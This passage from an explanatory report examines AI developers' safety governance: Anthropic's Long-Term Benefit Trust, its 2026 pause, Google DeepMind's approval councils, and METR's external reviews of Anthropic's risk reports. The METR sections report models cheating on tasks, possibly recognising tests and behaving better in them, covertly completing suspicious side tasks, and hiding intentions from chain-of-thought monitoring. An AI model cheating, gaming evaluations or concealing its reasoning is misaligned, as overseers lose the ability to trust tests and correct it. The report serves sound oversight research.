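| Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks | Chief executive and RSO approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Choice of external reviewer | Selects | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Change to the safety policy | Chief executive and RSO propose | Must approve | Gives advice |

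The last row matters because Anthropic changes the policy often, with five versions issued between February and July 2026. The Trust gained its new powers in one of these revisions, and the board could remove those powers in a later one after consulting the trustees.

### The dispute over the Trust's strength

Critics began questioning the Trust well before the flotation. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently change the rules that protected the Trust's power to elect directors, and outsiders did not know how large a majority this required. Trustees might therefore never use that power in a costly dispute, because they would have to expect the other side to try to take it away.

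The secrecy makes this hard to rule out. loops found signs of a separate voting agreement between the Trust and others, also unpublished, and speculated that it might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the agreement.

The Trust also works slowly. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they could replace directors, and the board could then replace the chief executive or order him to stop. This might take weeks, whereas a release takes a day. The directors would not have to follow the trustees' wishes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's mission of developing AI responsibly.

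Mowshowitz complains instead that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its recent appointments support his view, since neither Bernanke nor Cuéllar made his name in AI. A former central banker may be very good at resisting pressure from powerful people, but he would need help to judge whether a test had missed a model's dangerous abilities. The Trust could partly address this complaint by using its power to call in reviewers.

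Defenders can reply that choosing a majority of the board gives the Trust about as much power as anyone can have over a company without running it. Executives know that the Trust chooses most of the directors who can dismiss them, so it might influence decisions without ever removing a director. An override also has a legitimate purpose, because the Trust was an experiment whose members choose their own successors, and without an override nobody could correct trustees who had become incompetent or lost interest in the mission. Requiring a supermajority at least prevents a bare majority of investors from abolishing the Trust because it delayed a profitable product.

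The reply is convincing about investors, particularly now that the founders can outvote them. It is weaker if the founders themselves want to take a risk that the trustees think unwise. The founders could then overrule the Trust with the employees' help, and most employees would have a financial interest in the outcome. Employees might still side with the Trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. No such dispute is publicly known.

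### Checks by employees and an outside firm

Employees are the largest group who can see the evidence. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of the policy, at least 200 employees must have that access, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The 200 could include many sceptics, but the policy does not specify who chooses them.

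Staff who believe Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. They can take complaints about the RSO to a member of the board. In March 2026 Anthropic published revised rules that also let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports, including any that Anthropic could not substantiate. If the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The policy does not require it to tell the Trust. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

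Anthropic is to hire a third party to check about once a year whether it followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO both approved a report, that the board received the internal criticism and that 200 employees had access to the full text, but it would not judge whether the report underestimated the danger.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The delay did little harm, and a check of procedure would easily catch it. Anthropic also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. It thought the effect was probably small. But this kind of mistake can make a dangerous model look safe, and a reviewer who only confirms that the tests took place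 on time would miss it.

### The pause of November 2026

Eleven days after the flotation, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was holding back some of its most advanced work. He did so in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed new laws to slow AI development. He described three separate delays:

- **General release.** Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had found them not yet good enough for more capable models.
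- **Internal use.** It had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Training.** It had put back the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

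News reports did not always distinguish the pause in training from the pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay in releasing a model, while Ortutay and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the six weeks applied to training. The second account fits better with Amodei's statement about releases, which gave a condition for ending the pause but no date.

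Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Amodei and the press accounts attribute these decisions to the company. CyberScoop, Nolan and Ortutay do not report a board vote, a request from the Trust or an objection from either. The executives most likely made the decisions, since the policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and the RSO. The policy also lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, without approval from the board or the Trust. Neither body is known to have played any part, though either may have given advice in private.

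The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's management will sometimes accept a delay that its policy does not require. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock-market filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and its decision to delay training unilaterally counts against that. It is less clear whether the pause had a commercial cost, since Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, because more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI company.

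The November decision to hold back the model is much weaker evidence about the board and the Trust, because nobody had to restrain an executive who had already decided to stop. Amodei writes in the essay that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a dangerous model, and in November Anthropic was willing. A harder case could come in January, if the executives consider the new safeguards adequate and the trustees do not. The trustees could then ask for an external review of the next Risk Report or start replacing directors. But the executives could resume without the trustees' approval unless the argument for going ahead relied heavily on what rivals were doing.

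## Google DeepMind's internal safety councils

Google DeepMind requires internal approval before it releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. Its current policy, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), does not name the body that gives this approval and refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Another Google document suggests that this is a group called the Launch Review forum. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish who makes the equivalent decision.

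### From a warning to an approval

The framework has two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm, for example by helping people with modest resources build a biological weapon. A Tracked Capability Level, new in version 3.1, marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. The Critical levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google has set Tracked levels only for weapons and misalignment.

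Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. A later version might cross a Critical level before the next full round of tests, so Google also sets an earlier "alert threshold" for each level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the Critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds new safeguards, but if staff think the Critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. The framework does not specify who, if anyone, must approve the plan.

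Once a model reaches a Tracked or Critical level, staff test its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a Critical level, they also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model only after the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable, so the function can formally stop a release by withholding approval.

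If a model is below every threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable without this step. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, the rule covers external releases but not use inside Google. For automated research and misalignment risks, it also covers high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure, but not further training. The governance function can also give a small group of trusted testers access to a model before Google completes its full assessment.

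When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may argue that releasing its model adds little danger because an equally capable rival model with weaker safeguards is already public. Anthropic can make the same argument, but its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on it. Google's framework requires no extra approval for using this argument.

### The three councils and the Launch Review forum

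An earlier version of the framework was more specific. It named three bodies that might review and approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. According to the company's *Responsibility & Safety* web page, the council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council to guard against extreme risks from future AGI systems. The Responsibility and Safety Council has the broader job of checking research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles. Google DeepMind has previously named executives Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as its co-chairs. Much less is known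 about the Trust and Compliance Council, and no full list of members appears to be public for any of the three councils.

Version 3.1 does not mention these councils. Its new governance section is a single paragraph about a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure with legal, compliance and safety reviews. In its newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the new thresholds but called the governance section thin. It also noted that version 3.1 was the only version without a press release. Google DeepMind instead added a note about the new thresholds to its September 2025 announcement of version 3.0.

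The councils may still do the same work. But the framework no longer gives them a role, so Google could move the approval to a different group without changing its published policy, and outsiders might not notice.

Google's February *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI contains the clearest public statement about who can stop a release. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new models and "approves model releases", so it can presumably refuse them too. The forum is probably the framework's "governance function", at least for external releases, though Google does not say so explicitly in either document.

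Google also describes an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Unlike Legg's similarly named council, it advises the board and management on the long-term benefits and risks of AGI. Google gives it no part in approving launches, so the Alphabet directors on it have no known power comparable to that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

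### What Google promises to outsiders

The framework is firm about internal steps and much looser about outside experts and governments.

| Subject | Google's wording | What it commits Google to |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that has reached a threshold | Release happens "only after" the governance function accepts the risk | A fixed rule, although Google chooses the reviewers and decides what is acceptable |
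| A model that reaches an alert threshold | Google "will assess" it, with internal and external experts "as needed" | An assessment, but not necessarily one that involves an outsider |
| Outside bodies, including governments | "Where appropriate, we may engage" them | Nothing, since Google only gives itself permission |
| Warning governments about a dangerous model | "We aim to share relevant information" | An intention, which applies only under certain conditions |
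| Telling other organisations | Google "may also consider disclosing information" | Nothing |

The framework provides for warning a government only if Google concludes that a model has reached a Critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google must also think that sharing the information would make frontier AI safer. If Google believed that its safeguards worked, the framework would give it no reason to tell a government that the model had crossed a Critical level. A government that doubted the safeguards might never hear of the model from Google, unless a law required Google to report it.

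Some of this flexibility is understandable, because outside specialists are scarce and some details of a biological weapons test are dangerous to share. But Google could protect those details and still promise that at least one outsider would examine every model at a Critical level.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing a model card, a short document on a model's uses, limits and safety tests. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

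Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023, and again when it signed up to a G7 code of conduct. Google also did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

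The six-page model card appeared on 16 April and did not mention external testing. Bankston called it "meager" and, as Fortune reported, suggested that Google might have released its most powerful model before it finished the safety tests, or might have adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model was available to all users. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. It promised a more detailed report with the final version of the model and said it would publish such reports once per model family.

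On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers", without saying who they were. The dispute continued into August, when British lawmakers published an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about external evaluations and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. A Google DeepMind spokesperson then told Fortune that the institute and other outside testers check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The spokesperson also said the company was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul.

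The reply showed that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5, but not what it found or whether it had finished before the public could use the model. Google's defence is strongest on external testing, because the Seoul text only called for companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved. It is weaker on the late model card, because Google was offering the "preview" widely to American college students at the time, and the label does not seem to justify delaying the safety documentation.

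### Outside testing from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 4 Argon

Google has used outside testers since the first Gemini models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the testers had several weeks with a version from February 2024. They could send the model questions and turn its safety filters down or off, but they could not inspect its internal workings. They also met Google's teams regularly to present their work and hear suggestions about what to test next. These meetings probably made the tests more useful to Google, but they also gave the company some influence over what the testers examined.

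Google's reporting improved with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Mowshowitz credited the company with publishing a model card and safety results on release day, unlike with Gemini 2.5, but was disappointed that it did not name the outside testing institutions. Google does name several in its progress report. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from the private evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Journalists and researchers can now at least ask these testers whether they had enough time and access. The progress report does not include the testers' findings.

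Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. On 30 September 2026 the company said it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Thirteen days later it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The delay shows that Google will hold back a model for a short time, but it does not show whether a council or the Launch Review forum asked for the delay.

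Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing and separate sections on external testing related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is a large change from the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which omitted external testing.

Outsiders are less able to check whether the threshold for accelerating AI research has been reached, because the framework lets Google base this judgment partly on information about its own progress. An outsider who can only send questions to Argon cannot measure how fast Google's researchers are working. Google concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end, although models were automating some parts of the work.

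Outside researchers have also reviewed one of Google DeepMind's safety cases, a written argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports new problems serious enough to affect what the argument covered and how far decision-makers could rely on it. This is good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. However, the framework does not require Google to submit its safety cases to outside reviewers or to answer reviewers' objections. Google also took part in METR's joint assessment of four developers in early 2026.

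### Six questions for Google's reviewers

On two of the six questions, the published documents show that the reviewers lack independence. Google employs the people known to lead the councils, and the framework gives reviewers no right to publish their views. Most of the other answers are incomplete because Google has not published the details, and the actual arrangements may be better or worse than outsiders assume.

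| Question | What is known | What does not appear to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the reviewer? | Legg leads the AGI Safety Council | Who chooses the members of the councils and the Launch Review forum |
| Who pays? | Google employs the known leaders | Whether any member comes from outside the company |
| What does the reviewer see, and when? | The assessment of remaining risk, and any safety case, before an external release | Whether reviewers can see the underlying test results or order more tests |
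| Who sets the question? | Google's framework, which asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable | How much risk the reviewers accept in practice |
| Who controls publication? | Google | Whether it keeps a record of objections that other employees can read |
| What follows from disagreement? | The release has to wait until the governance function accepts the risk | Whether executives can overrule or replace the reviewers, and whether the reviewers have ever refused a release |

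The last question matters most. OpenAI states that its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, whereas Google's framework has no such provision. If the framework is complete, Google's reviewers have a veto that OpenAI's internal advisers lack. But the framework mentions "escalation procedures" without explaining them, and these might allow a more senior executive to approve a release that the forum had refused.

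## METR's reviews of Anthropic's written risk reports

Anthropic has made stricter commitments on external review than Google, whose framework lets the company decide whether any outsider sees its safety cases. Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out who may review a Risk Report, what the reviewer has to cover and when Anthropic must obtain a review. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk documents in 2025, before Anthropic had any such rule, and had published three more reviews by October 2026.

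### Who may review a report, and on what terms

Anthropic describes external review as an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. A reviewer needs significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to accept the aims its developer is training into it. The reviewer also needs reasons to be candid, so Anthropic says it should not use teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

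The conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

These minimum standards leave gaps. They do not cover former Anthropic employees, people who hope to work there, or donors to the reviewing organisation who own Anthropic shares. A consultancy that earned most of its income from AI companies might also meet them, since it would not depend on those companies entirely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has to approve the choice, could refuse such a reviewer.

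Anthropic sends reviewers the Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may make this a requirement.

Reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic can split the sections among specialists as long as somebody reviews each one. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning. They explain any disagreement with its main claims and recommend ways to reduce the risks.

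METR's reviewers also assess what Anthropic removed from the public version, including whether its stated reasons are convincing and whether the removed material matters to any of their disagreements. They can then tell readers of the public version that an objection depends on a removed passage without revealing the passage.

Reviewers must protect confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about its conduct during the review.

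### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain at least one full review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

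Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. If progress normally increases the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only that version cannot tell whether to agree with the report's conclusions.

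| | Significantly redacted | Not significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly capable model** | Anthropic must obtain a full review | Review is optional, and readers can judge the argument for themselves |
| **Less capable model** | Review is optional, although readers cannot properly check the argument | Review is optional, and readers can judge the argument for themselves |

Different people judge the two conditions. For the first, that a model is highly capable, the policy's only wording is "if we conclude", where "we" presumably means the two executives who approve the report. The second is met if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks the report is significantly redacted. The Trust can therefore decide that a report is significantly redacted but apparently not that a model is highly capable, though it can request a review in any of the four cases.

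The review requirement is weakest when a less capable model has a heavily redacted report. Evidence about how much AI speeds up a company's research is commercially sensitive, so the company is likely to redact it. If Anthropic concludes from such evidence that a model falls short of the threshold, external review becomes optional, and the public cannot check that conclusion.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had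 already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic's duty to obtain a review applied in November 2026. METR's opinion could not make a review compulsory, because the rule depends on what Anthropic concludes. The delays Anthropic announced later that month do not show that the duty applied either. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic could put that commitment into effect while its model was still approaching the threshold, and it can also pause for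 reasons the policy does not list.

### The pilot of October 2025

All of METR's reviews up to October 2026 were voluntary or experimental. The first was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later contain. They argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They wrote that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

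METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report and other material that Anthropic shared: samples of data from its alignment tests, the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy, and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or correct, and the answers remain private. These assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else essential that METR had not seen.

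Anthropic later corrected one of these answers, which concerned training pressure on a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Developers often read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

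METR also tried to check the answers independently. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer's account cannot provide much assurance about a whole company.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic's argument concerned complex tasks, but METR thought that concealing a bad motive might be a simple behavior that a model could learn in training and carry out almost automatically. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, though it still considered such concealment unlikely given Opus 4's limited capabilities.

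### Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026

The second review covered a similar report on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted text and another draft from the stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published its findings on 12 March.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than elsewhere. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how much difference it made.

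METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, though none of it was severe. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. But it gave METR the impression that other problems might have gone unnoticed, and METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

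METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6, when instructed to, was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments behind this finding had some flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about the result, but slightly more concerned that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

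The public version of the report left out five passages. METR thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it believed Anthropic could safely release part of one of them. The omitted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's third review, published in May 2026, centred on the survey. It covered the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's first full Risk Report, from February. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use these tests to show that the model fell short and asked its staff instead.

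The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Five of the 16 respondents did not initially give the lowest-risk answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and concluded that they had been considering a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

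That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR rated the miscount a significant issue.

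METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes other flaws, which are harder to correct because they affect what the survey could have shown even if the count had been perfect.

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is a long way from "very low".
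- **The wording leaned towards "no".** Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and introduced the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- **Anthropic followed up selectively.** It went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have found it harder to defend a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
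- **Employees may be poor judges.** METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can estimate such effects accurately, especially for a model they have not used for long.
- **The sample was small.** Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and all of them had said "no" at once, this would be statistically compatible with about one in six of its staff disagreeing.

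METR considered the last flaw minor, along with the wording and the follow-up. It rated the coarse answers and the reliance on employees' judgment as significant.

METR found two further gaps in the argument. Anthropic had looked for full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically before then. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research before other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and added that it lacked the expertise to investigate the question deeply.

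METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. But it also had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science.

In response to METR's draft, Anthropic was expected to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements. METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for these changes, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. The corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey much more informative. For future surveys, METR suggested adding an answer option such as "less than 1%", surveying more people and using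 neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient.

### A lighter review in October 2026

By August 2026 Anthropic had much stronger models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month focused its misalignment analysis on two of them, Mythos 5 and one Anthropic called Model 2. The argument had also become more elaborate, with eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also listed several limitations, one of which was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. This had been METR's first major objection in March.

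Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a review they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In the pilot, METR had found the mistake about training pressure by asking for more detail about an answer. Reviewers who have only the finished document can find weak inferences, but they are much less likely to discover factual errors.

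A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) included METR's questions about the Risk Report's methodology in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a long critique of the company. He had already made his own objections to the report in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he complained that Anthropic conceded versions of these objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. He also found it odd that Anthropic did not treat cyberattacks as one of the main threats.

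His second complaint reflects a limit of reviewing a company's own document. Anthropic chooses which threats a Risk Report covers, and section 3.6 requires reviewers to judge the report's claims. They can write that Anthropic left out an important threat, but they would have no internal analysis of that threat to examine. METR has argued since the pilot that outsiders should also make their own assessments, based on their own views of what could go wrong.

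### Trust and the veto

After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. For instance, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, although these estimates were important to its view of what the model could do.

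Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

| Report under review | Dates of the review | Anthropic's rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | To check the text before publication, with an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | No changes |
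| Opus 4.6, sabotage | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | To redact and to veto publication | METR made one minor point less revealing about how Anthropic trained the model |
| February 2026, automated R&D | 6 March to May 2026 | To redact and to veto publication | No redactions |
| August 2026, misalignment | Published 20 October 2026 | To redact and to veto publication | No redactions, but METR made minor changes after feedback |

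Anthropic never used the veto on these reviews, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the October check. An unused veto can still influence a reviewer, who knows that the company could block a harsh verdict. In the two spring reviews, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the company had blocked publication.

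The veto is nevertheless hard to reconcile with section 3.6, where Anthropic promises reviewers that it will restrict only confidential information. In the spring, METR called the process a pilot and said it wanted to limit Anthropic's redaction rights in future. For the review published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

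### Changes to documents and decisions

METR's reviews led Anthropic to make its risk reports more accurate. METR's draft review of the pilot report listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, largely because Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime. Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 report resolved another two significant issues and six minor ones.

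There is some evidence that METR's reviews have affected Anthropic's methods. In the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on a model's written reasoning, and it found it promising that the company had suggested steps in this direction for future models. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, up from 10%. This would do more for safety than a better-worded report, because Anthropic might catch misbehaviour as it happened.

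None of the four reviews is known to have changed a decision to train, use or release a model. They all came too late to affect the models' original release. Customers were already using Opus 4 and 4.1 when METR began the pilot, and Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its second review. By the time METR completed the third, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the findings did not apply.

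A late review can still be useful because Anthropic could withdraw a model or restrict its use if a reviewer found a serious flaw, and because staff who expect outside criticism have a reason to argue more carefully next time. METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR reject a report's main conclusion. It did not use the label in its first three reviews, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to such a finding.

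The timing of reviews will matter more as models improve. METR was confident in Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used it for weeks, and then months, without a disaster. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, and no reviewer could have supplied it. If a model might be capable of causing a catastrophe, a reviewer would have to reach a verdict without that evidence.

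## METR's joint assessment of four developers in early 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports all started from an argument that Anthropic had written. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR chose the question itself and investigated Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. The companies gave METR access between 16 February and 16 March, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May.

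METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 had inspired it to extend risk assessment to the whole industry. In a progress report that autumn, METR set out a plan to regularly assess each company for the risk of people losing control of its AI systems, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It told donors that this work could use about $5 million in 2026.

### What the companies supplied

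Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, which customers often see only as a summary. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

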